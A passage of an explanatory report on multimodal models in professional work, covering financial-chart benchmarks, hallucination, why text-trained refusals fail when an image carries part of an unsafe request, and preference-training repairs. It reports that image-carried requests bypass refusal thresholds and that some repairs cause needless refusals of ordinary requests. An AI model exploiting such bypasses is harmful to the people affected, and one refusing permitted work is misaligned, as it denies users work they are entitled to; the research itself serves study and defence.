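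Even the best model failed half of the questions with false premises. More reasoning did not help GPT-5, which scored 34.4% overall at its default setting. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and scientific charts differ from financial ones, but a firm can easily run the same test by asking a model why a figure fell in a year when it rose.

### Explanations the chart does not support

A chart can show that revenue fell from $50 million to $45 million, but not why. If a model adds that a competitor cut its prices, the claim needs support from the accompanying text.

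*ChartFI* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing models on financial charts, although its 896 charts are scientific. The researchers asked seven models to describe the charts in at least 150 words each, and another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the descriptions. About 95% of the points made by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were accurate, compared with 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 73% for Llama 4 Scout. Typical errors included matching a colour to the wrong category and misjudging the height of an unlabelled bar. Even at 95% accuracy, a description that makes 20 points will contain one false point on average.

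Gemini 3 Flash had the best score for explaining causes, 2.54 out of 5. These scores don't show how often models invented explanations, because the judge also marked descriptions down for giving no explanation or a generic one, though the prompt had not asked for causes. A model that sensibly kept to what the chart showed would also have scored badly. To measure invention, a tester would have to list each causal claim and look for its source in the report.

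### Fund documents, and mistakes that carry over

In *When Tables Go Crazy*, Mouilleron, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on French investment documents such as fund prospectuses. Their test, SCRIBE Finance, has 1,204 questions that a financial data specialist checked. It includes 65 multiple-choice questions set in dialogues of five to ten turns, where later questions build on earlier answers. In one version the prompt included the correct earlier answers, and in the other it included the model's own. The table gives the percentage correct.

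| Model | Text | Tables | Charts | Dialogue, correct history | Dialogue, own history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 89.8 | 85.8 | 61.7 | 86.2 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.4 | 80.0 | 45.3 | 73.8 | 52.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 89.0 | 85.0 | 48.4 | 73.8 | 49.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 88.0 | 85.8 | 46.1 | 70.8 | 50.8 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 87.8 | 71.7 | 46.1 | 70.8 | 46.2 |
| Pixtral-12B | 88.4 | 51.7 | 34.4 | 63.1 | 52.3 |

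Every model did worse with its own history, by 11 to 28 points. Suppose a model gets each question right with probability a as long as its history is correct, and gets everything wrong after its first mistake. Its average over n turns would be

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} a^k$$

A model with a = 0.862 would average 58% over seven turns, almost exactly what Qwen3-VL-32B scored. Pixtral-12B, with a = 0.631, would average only 23%, but it scored 52.3%. Some of its later correct answers must have been lucky guesses or must not have depended on its earlier mistakes.

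Mouilleron and colleagues conclude that larger models offer no protection against this. The evidence is thin, because a score on 65 questions has a margin of error of about 12 points. The models also had to answer without showing any working, although the questions involve calculation. A model that can work through each step should make fewer first mistakes. An analyst can limit the damage by checking the first figures before asking anything that depends on them, or by giving the model the page with every question, rather than only with the first as in the test.

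### Two large Chinese tests

*VisFinEval* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 15,848 questions about eight kinds of financial image, including candlestick charts, statements and official seals. Alibaba's Qwen-VL-max scored highest of the 21 models, at 76.3%. Financial experts reviewed the questions, but another Qwen model had drafted them, which may have helped Qwen-VL-max.

The paper reports that the best model scored more than 14 points below financial experts, but the comparison used about 300 questions and only one expert, a doctoral student in finance. The student scored 88.0% and the model, Qwen-VL-max, scored 73.9%. The gap widened with the difficulty of the work, from 7.5 points on basic knowledge and data analysis to 11.1 on decision support and 23.7 on risk control and asset allocation. Reading the image is only part of those last tasks, so much of the gap probably comes from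 calculation and financial judgement. The researchers also sorted a sample of wrong answers into six types, but one type combines hallucination with irrational reasoning, so there is no separate rate for hallucination.

*CFBenchmark-MM*, by Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), comes closer to isolating the image's effect on a model's answers. It has 9,356 questions about charts and tables from Chinese research reports. Models answered from the question alone, with a written description of the chart, with the chart itself, and with both the description and the chart. GPT-4V, a model from 2023, wrote the descriptions. Each score given below is an average of accuracy on multiple-choice questions and partial credit on written answers.

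| Model | Question alone | With description | With chart | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 29.4 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 42.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 29.3 | 34.7 | 38.5 | 41.7 |
| InternLM-XComposer2-4KHD | 25.5 | 32.6 | 39.7 | 42.0 |

All three models improved more with the chart than with the description. Adding the description to the chart helped the two weaker models but lowered GPT-4V's score by 4.4 points. The researchers suggest that GPT-4V's own description gave it no new information, which would explain a lack of improvement but not a loss. More likely, the description contained mistakes or gaps, and GPT-4V relied on it rather than on the chart. An office that has a model summarise a chart and then asks questions about the summary runs the same risk.

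Two of GPT-4V's wrong answers show why a single accuracy score is hard to interpret. In one, it mixed up passenger figures for different airports and periods, and then miscalculated. In the other, it confused compound growth with average growth. For revenue of $40 million, $50 million and $45 million, the yearly changes are +25% and −10%, so average growth is 7.5% while compound growth is 6.1%. When the researchers asked about the two terms in text alone, GPT-4V correctly explained how they are related.

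### Price charts and the models of 2026

The most recent evidence comes from *Code-Interactive Visual Reasoning for Financial Candlestick Understanding* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, October 2026). Their test, FinKLineBench, has 1,200 questions about candlestick charts. Most models answered directly, but Fin-Thinker, which the researchers built from the small Qwen3.5-9B, wrote and ran code to crop the chart, line up dates and calculate. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

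| Model | Visual details | Dates and panels | Financial patterns | Combined reasoning | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.2 | 38.4 | 32.6 | 1.4 | 40.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.8 | 41.7 | 21.1 | 5.7 | 36.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.7 | 27.9 | 26.4 | 1.4 | 33.2 |
| Fin-Thinker | 97.7 | 51.8 | 47.8 | 14.3 | 53.2 |

These models can usually tell whether a bar shows a rise or a fall, but they do much worse when they have to find the right date and match it with that day's volume. Access to code alone did not help untrained Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 23.6% without it and 20.0% with it.

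FinKLineBench also separates hallucination from miscalculation. GPT-5.6 judged whether each response supported its answer with claims that were invented or contradicted by the chart, ignoring calculation errors based on correct readings. It found hallucinations in 16.7% of Claude Opus 4.8's responses and 4.1% of Fin-Thinker's. Claude got 59.9% of the questions wrong, so at least 43% of its responses were wrong without a detected hallucination. Some of these were presumably miscalculations, while others may have given too little reasoning to judge, since GPT-5.6 counted unclear cases as free of hallucination. The comparison may also favor Fin-Thinker, because GPT-5.6 had guided the collection of its training examples.

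None of these finance tests includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The newest models' high scores on the simple picture tasks in *Humanity's First Exam*, some of which use charts, suggest that they would read single values better than the models tested. Those scores are weaker evidence that they can follow several dates across several panels.

To give trading advice, a model must make a recommendation as well as read the evidence. In *E2A-Bench*, Wang, Xu and Wang (2026) asked 20 models to analyse 323 Chinese shares and make a recommendation on each. The models received 30 days of prices for each share, as text, as a chart and as both. A program checked the models' claims against ten facts calculated from the prices, such as whether the share was in an upward trend. It found no support for 61.2% of GPT-5.5's claims, 70.0% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 71.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

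Misread images cannot explain all of this, because a third of the requests supplied the prices only as text. Differing definitions probably matter too, since the program calculated the trend from the last 20 days, and a model that used all 30 could reach a different answer without misreading anything. A low rate can also be misleading, because a response with no checkable claims counted as having no unsupported ones. Gemma-4-E2B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 39.9%, but it recommended buying or selling in only 6.4% of cases.

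The researchers compared three pairs of models before and after extra training on financial material. In all three pairs, the ratio of "buy" to "sell" recommendations rose more than fourfold after the training, in one case from 1.4 to 6.1. The share of unsupported claims fell in two of the pairs, so a firm that tracked only hallucinations would have recorded an improvement in those two and missed the shift towards "buy" recommendations. Neither *E2A-Bench* nor the other finance studies here document a loss, or a regulator's finding, that resulted from a model misreading a chart or statement.

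## Why safety training on text does not fully carry over to images

In several of the tests described so far, models answered when they should have declined, for example by filling in illegible words on archive pages. Developers train language models to decline, but most of that training uses text.

### What the training teaches

Safety training shows a language model many requests with good and bad responses. It often uses preference training, which teaches the model to favour the better of two answers. The model learns to refuse harmful requests, include warnings when it answers risky ones, and admit when it does not know something.

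A developer who wants the model to read images then adds a vision encoder and a projector. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, describe the usual first stage, which trains only the projector. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{pre}} = -\log P(\text{caption} \mid \text{image})$$

so the projector learns whatever makes the language model produce the right caption. Nothing in this loss rewards refusing or admitting doubt. Later training could include refusals, but unsafe examples with images are much harder to collect than unsafe text, according to D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*. Most multimodal models therefore inherit their safety behaviour from the language model, and an image may reach it as vectors unlike those that triggered a refusal in training.

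### The measured gap

*MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, August 2026) compared 972 unsafe requests in text alone with versions in which an image carried part of the meaning. The table shows the percentage that each model refused.

| Model | Text alone | With image | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.56 | 0.62 | 40.94 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 30.35 | 4.01 | 26.34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.00 | 49.79 | 32.21 |
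| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 76.23 | 49.28 | 26.95 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.02 | 57.00 | 26.02 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.03 | 46.91 | 22.12 |

The average fall for the four open models was 31.61 percentage points. All six models are well behind the leading ones of December 2026.

The models might have refused less often because they missed the meaning of the image. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash judged that the text and image versions asked for the same thing in 97% and 98% of the unsafe pairs. But according to the printed instructions, these judges saw only the text half of each image request, so they could not confirm that the picture conveyed its part. A second check, in which GPT-5.4-mini read the four open models' answers to image requests they had not refused, is more convincing. It found that 83% to 98% of the answers engaged with the unsafe request at least partly. Most of LLaVA-NeXT's answers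 were only partial, but the other three models usually supplied what the request asked for.

The exact size of the gap is less certain. Elsewhere in the paper, unmodified LLaVA refuses about 196 (25.39%) of the 772 image requests in a test set drawn from these, but in the table above it refuses six (0.62%) of all 972. Refusals were probably counted differently in the two measurements.

### A threshold that images fail to reach

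Zhang, Li and colleagues then looked inside the four open models. They averaged a model's internal vectors for text requests it had refused, subtracted the average for harmless ones, and treated the difference as a direction d that leads towards refusal. Next they pushed the vectors of 20 harmless requests along d until each answer turned into a refusal. The median push gave them a threshold τ. For a request x with an image, the distance past the threshold is

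$$\delta(x) = (e(x) - \mu) \cdot d - \tau$$

where e(x) is the model's vector for the request and μ is the average for harmless requests with images. A positive δ should lead to a refusal. In Qwen2.5-VL, 91.56% of the unsafe text requests passed the threshold for text, but only 42.59% of the image versions passed the one for images.

The refusal mechanism still worked when an image was present. When the researchers pushed harmless image requests along d by the threshold amount, the models refused 68% to 92% of them, compared with 0% to 18% after an equal push in an unrelated direction. The paper concludes that models keep their safety mechanism but that images bypass it. This is good evidence about the last step, the refusal, but weaker evidence about whether a model recognises harm in a picture, because the push supplied the signal that recognition should have produced.

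### The modality gap

One possible reason safety training on text does not fully carry over to images is the modality gap, the separation between a model's internal representations of images and of text. Yang, Stice and colleagues found that image vectors in LLaVA were more than 30 times as far from text vectors as text vectors were from each other. Across five models, those with larger gaps tended to give more unsafe answers. The correlation was 0.78 for the gap measured after pretraining and 0.71 for the gap measured after fine-tuning. With only five models, correlations this large could easily arise by chance.

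Their training experiment is better evidence. The method, called REGAP, adds a penalty for the distance between image vectors and text vectors during pretraining:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{pre}} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n} \lVert v_a - t_b \rVert^2$$

Here v and t are the m image vectors and n text vectors for one example, and α keeps the penalty from outweighing the caption loss. REGAP lowered LLaVA's average rate of unsafe answers from 50.4% to 44.8%, and the largest drop on any one test set was 16.3 points. The underlying language model gave unsafe answers to 12.4% of the requests when they were presented as text, so REGAP closed about 15% of the difference between the two models. The modality gap seems to contribute to the problem, but narrowing it this way left most of the problem unsolved.

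Distance alone also cannot explain why an image sometimes makes a model refuse more. In September 2026, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white image to requests that did not mention one. They tested 17 open models, five of them both with and without reasoning, which made 22 settings. With H for the share of harmful requests refused and F for the share of harmless ones refused, they calculated

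$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A lower c means more refusals overall. The blank image clearly changed c in 17 of the 22 settings, making the model stricter in 10 and looser in 7. Qwen3-VL-2B went from refusing 40.0% of harmless but risky-sounding requests to refusing 74.1%. An ordinary photograph had nearly the same effect as the blank image, while extra text of the same length mostly did not.

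D'Incà and colleagues found something similar in Gemma 3 4B, whose internal representations of both harmless and harmful pictures lay towards refusal. Strengthening the refusal signal at one layer made the model refuse 96.4% of harmless pictures. Subtracting the average vector for randomly coloured images separated the harmful pictures from the harmless ones. Images therefore seem to shift the refusal signal regardless of what they show, and the direction of that shift varies between models.

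### A compact mechanism for text only

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* that models have a compact refusal mechanism for text and nothing comparable for images. In each of ten open models, they found between 48 and 130 neurons that text refusals depended on (88 on average, and less than 0.01% of the total). When they repeated the search with harmful images, they found between zero and nine, and the effect of these neurons mostly disappeared on new images. Refusals of harmful images also depended partly on the text neurons, which suggests that the models assess images largely through the mechanism they learned from text.

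The paper also reports that text refusals occupy about five directions in the model's internal space, while image refusals occupy at least 50. This evidence is weaker because the five text directions accounted for only a 5-point change in refusals in Qwen2.5-VL, and the paper acknowledges that it cannot separate the complexity of visual safety from the general complexity of images.

When the question was neutral, these models tended to refuse more often if the picture contained the harmful request in writing. They refused 61% to 100% of those pictures, compared with 10% to 93% of harmful pictures without the written request. This suggests that, in professional work, safety training may carry over better to a scanned letter than to an X-ray or a photograph of an accident.

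Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that refusal depends primarily on the text of the request rather than the image. Zhang, Feng and colleagues call this incorrect, but the two sets of results are largely compatible. Li, Zhang and colleagues chose harmful requests that models nearly always refuse as text, so their refusal rates could barely rise even if images made models refuse more readily. Zhang, Feng and colleagues included borderline requests, where the increase is clear. Adding a blank image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate from 96.9% to 98.5% on harmful requests and from 50.3% to 77.6% on harmless ones.

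### Harmless words with a risky picture

In some requests, the words are harmless and only the picture reveals the risk. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to invite a friend to play a piano duet with both hands. The picture suggests that the friend may not be able to use both. In the paper's pilot test, responses were safe 98.3% of the time when the text expressed the harm and 53.3% when the image did.

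In 37% of the 200 Qwen3-VL-8B failures examined, the response ignored the visual cue. In the other 63%, the model responded to what the picture showed but did not connect it with any risk. For example, it gave no warning when it discussed a challenge to eat 1,000 burgers in 24 hours. A better image encoder would probably not help with this larger group.

The paper attributes the failures partly to attention. Harmful words received 16.23% of the attention to text, while harmful parts of the image received 2.98% of the attention to the image. These percentages are hard to compare because an image usually supplies many more vectors than a short question.

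This explanation covers different cases from the *MMAligner* study, which excludes risks that exist only in the image. A model with a good refusal threshold could still fail here, because it has to combine the text and the image to identify the risk.

### What the repairs achieved and cost

The MMAligner repair uses 200 pairs of requests to retrain a model so that unsafe image requests pass the refusal threshold. The training penalizes overshooting and moving harmless requests. Xiao and colleagues leave the model unchanged and add a learned signal, called SRT, while it runs. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on threatening images paired with neutral questions, a method called VSFA. The four tests in the table differ, so their results cannot be used to rank the repairs.

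| Repair | Effect on unsafe requests | Needless refusals | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| REGAP, LLaVA | Unsafe answers fell from 50.4% to 44.8% | Not measured | Score for reading text in photographs fell from 58.2 to 55.6 |
| MMAligner, four open models | Refusals rose from 38.1% to 99.8% | At most 3.3% | General score about 1.1% lower |
| SRT, Qwen3-VL-8B | Unsafe answers fell from 46.7% to 19.8% | Not measured directly | General score fell from 95.1 to 94.0 |
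| VSFA, four open models | Successful attacks fell from 39–69% to 14–24% | 1.8% to 3.5% | Under 0.5% on two knowledge tests |

MMAligner's 99.8% needs some qualification because its scoring instructions count a response as a refusal if it only describes the image without doing what the user asked. In one published example, the repaired LLaVA-NeXT describes the image and never declines the request. The figure for needless refusals is also imprecise, because the reported percentages are consistent with testing each model on about 60 harmless requests. Two refusals out of 60 would give 3.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 11%.

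The balance between safety and usefulness depends on settings that a buyer never sees. Halving MMAligner's penalty for overshooting kept refusals above 99% but lowered the average general score from 70.7 to 63.8. Further training can also undo part of the repair. Refusals fell to 83% after 1,000 ordinary training examples, so a hospital or law firm that adapts a model to its own documents should repeat its safety tests afterwards.

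SRT raised the share of Qwen3-VL-8B's responses that were both safe and helpful from 38.2% to 69.9%, so it did more than make the model refuse. But because all of the requests carried some risk, this does not show how SRT affects responses to ordinary ones.

Needless refusals get less attention than unsafe answers. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) describes them as largely overlooked for images, with only one earlier dataset, of 300 requests. *Safe in Its Own Words* (November 2026) reported that existing safety training supervised by a teacher model can make multimodal reasoning models refuse substantially more borderline requests. A doctor who asks about a photograph of a wound could easily get a needless refusal.

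### Training on images, text or both

In March 2026, Yang, Yang and colleagues tested whether training on images could close any gap left by text training. They used four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and trained three versions of each. The first was trained on 700 generated images of threatening scenes, with neutral questions such as "What does this image show?" The second was trained on safety text, and the third on a mixture. The image-trained version did best for all four models, with attack success rates 4 to 7 points lower than those of the version trained on the mixture.

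The researchers explain the difference by saying that text training changes only the language model, not the visual pathway. But their image training also kept the vision encoder frozen and updated only the language model, so this cannot fully explain the difference. The versions also differed in content, since the mixture included explicit refusals while the image version had only neutral questions and answers. The comparison therefore shows that this set of images worked better than these alternatives, but not that images are better than text when both teach the same lesson.

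The clearest benefit of the image training was fewer needless refusals. VLGuard, an older method that trains on labelled safe and unsafe examples, allowed almost the same share of attacks to succeed, but its models refused 9% to 13% of ordinary questions. With AdaShield, which adds a defensive prompt, models refused 25% to 31%. Teaching a model what to refuse can apparently make it refuse anything that looks similar.

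### From refusing to admitting ignorance

Nearly all of this evidence concerns harmful requests. A lawyer is more likely to ask a harmless question about a page that is not fully legible, and the refusal studies apply to that problem only by analogy.

A model that learned from text to say "I don't know" may not do so when the reason for doubt is a smudge on a scan. Both kinds of failure that Xiao and colleagues found could occur here. The model might not notice that the smudge hides a digit of the rent, or it might notice and give a figure anyway, much as Claude Opus 4.7 diagnosed melanoma after noting that the image was missing.

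But before a model can say that it cannot read a digit, it has to detect that its own evidence is weak. Refusing a harmful request depends instead on recognising what the request means. The encoder may turn a blurred 4 into vectors much like those of a clear 9. The language model would then have no indication of a problem, so an intact refusal mechanism would not help.

The most direct evidence, from REGAP, is discouraging. Bringing image vectors closer to text made LLaVA, a small, older model, safer but not more truthful. Its score on HallusionBench, a test of hallucination and visual illusion, was 28.0 before the change and 27.9 after it, and its score for reading text in photographs fell. Yang, Yang and colleagues state that they did not examine misinformation. Better evidence that models can learn to leave gaps comes from He and colleagues' training on damaged receipts and identity cards.

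Professional work needs models that can abstain partially, not just refuse more often. If one of 14 fields on a scanned lease is illegible, a useful answer gives the other 13 and marks the gap. Refusing the whole page is little help, and describing it without mentioning the gap is misleading.

A tester can check whether this behaviour carries over by presenting the same gap in two forms. In a typed copy of the lease, the rent reads "£2,[illegible]00", and in the scan, a smudge covers the same digit. If the model flags the rent as unreadable in the typed copy but gives a figure from the scan, the image did not trigger the behaviour. Asking separately whether any part of the page is illegible helps show whether the model detected the smudge. The test also needs clean scans, because a model that labels every page illegible would otherwise pass.

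## Changing preference training so that the image counts

A model that flags a missing digit in typed text may still make one up when a smudge hides the digit on a scan. One way to change this is preference training on pairs of answers about images, one correct and one containing a hallucination. But the usual form of this training can reach a low loss without making the model's answers depend more on the image.

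### The loss, step by step

Most of the studies below build on direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023. Each training example has an image m, a question q, a better answer y₊ and a worse answer y₋. For the X-ray with a small left effusion, the better answer might be "The effusion is on the left" and the worse one "The effusion is on the right". *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the derivation.

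It starts by giving every answer a reward r, a number for how good the answer is. The chance that a judge prefers the better answer depends on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_+ \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(r(m,q,y_+) - r(m,q,y_-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The second step looks for the model that earns the most reward without moving far from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model before training. That best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward:

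$$\pi(y \mid m,q) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m,q)\; e^{r(m,q,y)/\beta}}{Z(m,q)}$$

Here β controls how strongly training holds the model to the reference, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Write ρ(m, y) for the log-ratio log(π/π_ref), which measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(m,q,y) = \beta\,\rho(m,y) + \beta \log Z(m,q)$$

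Nobody can calculate Z in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But both answers in a pair share the same image and question, so Z cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The loss is the negative logarithm of the remaining probability:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta[\rho(m,y_+) - \rho(m,y_-)]\big)$$

Before training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.693. With β at 0.1, a gap of 3 between them lowers the loss to 0.554, and a gap of 50 lowers it to 0.007.

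### Lowering the loss from wording alone

Suppose training makes certain wording more likely whatever the image shows. It multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor e^g, where g depends only on the question and the words of the answer, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The rescaling is the same for both answers, so it cancels:

$$\rho(m,y_+) - \rho(m,y_-) = g(q,y_+) - g(q,y_-)$$

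The image no longer appears on the right-hand side. If the better answers are recognisable from their wording, the model can push the loss towards zero without getting any better at reading X-rays.

In medical preference training, the better and worse answers can often be told apart by their form. In *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) point out that developers commonly use the dataset's reference answer as the better one and a model's own output as the worse one. The references tend to be shorter and more structured. When the researchers trained a model on such pairs, it copied the length of the references and became better at ranking the pairs, but its medical accuracy did not improve.

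They also had three trained models score the same correct chest X-ray reports, and recorded which model had raised the probability of the medical words most. The DPO model did so in 14.0% of reports, when an even split would be 33%, which means that DPO strengthened those words less than the two rival methods did. The 14.0% is a share of reports, not the share of DPO's effect that falls on medical words.

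*mDPO* (2024) found, on everyday photographs, that a model trained on preference pairs with all the images removed scored about as well as one trained with the images.

### Comparing the true image with a damaged one

The remedy in *mDPO* was a second loss that keeps the answer fixed and changes the image. The better answer has to gain more probability with the true image m than with a damaged copy m′, in this case a random crop:

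$$L_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta[\rho(m,y_+) - \rho(m',y_+)]\big)$$

The table works this out for β = 0.1.

| Log-ratio with the true image | Log-ratio with the damaged image | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.693 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.554 |
| 0 | −3 | 0.554 |

A log-ratio of 3 means that the answer is about 20 times as likely as it was before training. If it becomes 20 times as likely with both the true image and the damaged one, the loss does not change, so this term does not reward learning a style. The last row shows a weakness, because the model can lower the loss by the same amount by making the answer less likely with the damaged image, without making it more likely with the true one.

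For this reason, mDPO adds a third loss, called an anchor, that depends only on the true image: −log σ(βρ(m, y₊)). This loss is 0.693 when the log-ratio ρ is 0, falls to 0.554 if ρ rises to 3, and increases to 0.854 if ρ drops to −3.

The combination helped on photographs. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025) lists results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER, a test that checks descriptions of photographs for invented objects. Invented objects appeared in 35.0% of descriptions before training and 24.5% after mDPO.

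### Symmetric pairs

Liu and colleagues object that the image term does not follow from the theory behind DPO. Z depends on the image, so it does not cancel when the two images differ. The true difference in reward includes an extra part,

$$\beta\,[\log Z(m,q) - \log Z(m',q)]$$

which mDPO leaves out. Their replacement, SymMPO, takes a second real photograph that resembles the first and has its own correct answer. Each answer is then the better one for its own image and the worse one for the other:

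$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta[\rho(m,y) - \rho(m,y')]\big) - \log \sigma\big(\beta[\rho(m',y') - \rho(m',y)]\big)$$

Each half compares two answers about one image, so Z cancels again. The symmetry also means that only a change that depends on the image can lower both halves of the loss, which seems more important in practice. A model that merely learns to favour the wording of y lowers the first half but raises the second. With a gap of 3, the two halves are 0.554 and 0.854, which add up to 1.409, slightly worse than the 1.386 it started with. However, SymMPO still includes the ordinary DPO loss, and a preference for certain wording can lower that part of the total.

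Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with each method on the same 21,400 image-question pairs. All figures are percentages.

| | Untrained | DPO | mDPO | SymMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with an invented object (Object HalBench) | 56.5 | 12.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| Answers with a hallucination (MMHal-Bench) | 56.2 | 49.0 | 50.0 | 42.7 |
| Correct yes/no answers (AMBER) | 71.8 | 71.3 | 80.6 | 82.6 |
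| General ability (MMStar) | 33.3 | 33.4 | 34.2 | 34.8 |

The yes/no results fit the argument about wording. DPO did not change accuracy, while the methods that compare images raised it by about 9 to 11 points. The MMHal-Bench result is less certain, because that test has only 96 images and SymMPO's lead over mDPO comes to seven answers. Most of the yes/no gain does not come from symmetric pairs, since accuracy was still 81.7% when the researchers removed only that part of the loss.

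Plain DPO did best on full descriptions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the machine-written captions behind their training pairs, which missed fine details. But DPO used pairs from the same captions, so the missing details explain the gap only if they harm the other two methods more.

### Changing the labels, the weights and the context

CHAIR-DPO, by Compagnoni and colleagues, keeps the basic DPO loss but changes how pairs get their labels. It samples two answers from the model being trained and runs an object detector on the photograph. It labels as better the answer with the smaller share of mentioned objects that the detector did not find, and discards ties. Because both answers come from the same model, they should differ less in style than a reference and a model's output do. The detector recognizes only a fixed list of everyday objects, so it could not tell a real lung nodule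 from an invented one.

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, changed how much each word counts. Earlier methods put more weight on words that already respond to the image, which leaves out whatever the model fails to see. The new method, UE-DPO, blurs the image and notes which word ŵ the model would then write in place of the correct word w. It compares the model's raw scores for the two words when the image is clear:

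$$u = \text{score}(\hat{w} \mid \text{clear image}) - \text{score}(w \mid \text{clear image})$$

A high u means that the model keeps its guess despite the clear image. If blurring the image also has little effect on w, then w gets up to 30% more weight in LLaVA-1.5-7B and up to 15% more in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. In the worse answer, some words that do depend on the image get a smaller penalty, because a bad answer may contain correct observations.

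This could backfire in professional work. If the encoder has lost a detail completely, training the model harder to produce the right word teaches it to guess. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not be able to perceive very small objects.

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, dealt with context that the model ignores. In their main experiments, the context is a correct caption added to the prompt. They measure how far the caption increases the model's preference for the better answer, where x is the full input and x′ is the input without the caption:

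$$\text{CPG} = \beta[\rho(x,y_+) - \rho(x,y_-)] - \beta[\rho(x',y_+) - \rho(x',y_-)]$$

After ordinary DPO, this gain was close to zero. The paper's method, C²-DPO, adds the loss −log σ(CPG), which stays at 0.693 unless the caption makes a difference. It also adds a DPO loss on the input without the caption, to keep the better answer ranked above the worse one there too.

The table gives the percentage of AMBER descriptions with an invented object, and the main cost that each paper reports.

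| Method and model | Untrained | Ordinary DPO | New method | Cost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR-DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 35.0 | not given | 14.7 | Share of real objects mentioned fell from 51.7 to 46.6 |
| UE-DPO, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 44.4 | 22.6 | 14.7 | Yes/no accuracy fell from 90.0 to 85.1 |
| C²-DPO, Qwen2-VL-2B | 35.5 | 39.9 | 16.1 | General score on MM-Vet fell from 49.9 to 49.1 |

All three drawbacks are small next to the gains, but the first two would matter in a hospital. A model trained with CHAIR-DPO invents fewer objects partly because it names fewer objects overall, and a radiology model that did the same would miss findings. With a milder setting, the model left out fewer real objects, mentioning 48.7% of them, and 18.4% of its descriptions contained an invented object. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower yes/no accuracy to caution, because the model answers "yes" less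 often after training.

The choice of training pairs may matter more than the formula. When LLaVA-1.5-7B was trained on 5,700 pairs with human feedback, its hallucination rate was 22.9% with ordinary DPO and 17.4% with UE-DPO. On 16,000 pairs with AI feedback, the rates were 13.4% and 12.5%. Most of C²-DPO's improvement also came from its captions, since an earlier method that used them without the new loss had reached 17.5%.

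Ko and colleagues also tried removing the image instead of the caption, which is closer to what mDPO does. This gave an AMBER rate of 18.2%, no better than without the correction. They suggest that removing the image destabilises the comparison because the image is the main evidence. Whatever the reason, the C²-DPO results are stronger evidence that a model can learn to use a caption than that it can learn to use an image.

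### Building pairs from medical images

Doctors' time is expensive, so the main methods for building medical preference pairs don't ask doctors which answer is better. *MMedPO* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2024) uses the dataset's reference as the better answer. For the worse one, it samples several answers from LLaVA-Med and has GPT-4o pick the one that most clearly conflicts with the reference. If none is bad enough, GPT-4o writes a false answer.

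MMedPO then weights each pair. Several medical language models, which are not given the image, exchange assessments of the false answer's clinical relevance until they converge on a score. An answer that places a gallstone in the lung gets a low score, because a model learns little from rejecting such an implausible answer. For the image comparison, a separate tool marks the area that probably contains the disease, and the method adds noise there. The tool's confidence becomes the weight.

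MMedPO raised LLaVA-Med's accuracy on the closed questions in SLAKE from 61.3% to 73.1%. DPO reached 62.0%, and ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce reference answers, reached 65.6%. The paper's larger headline gain, 51.7% on written reports, is less impressive because it is measured by word overlap and fine-tuning achieves nearly the same. On one set of chest X-ray reports, the average BLEU score rose from 14.6 to 22.8 with fine-tuning and to 23.5 with MMedPO.

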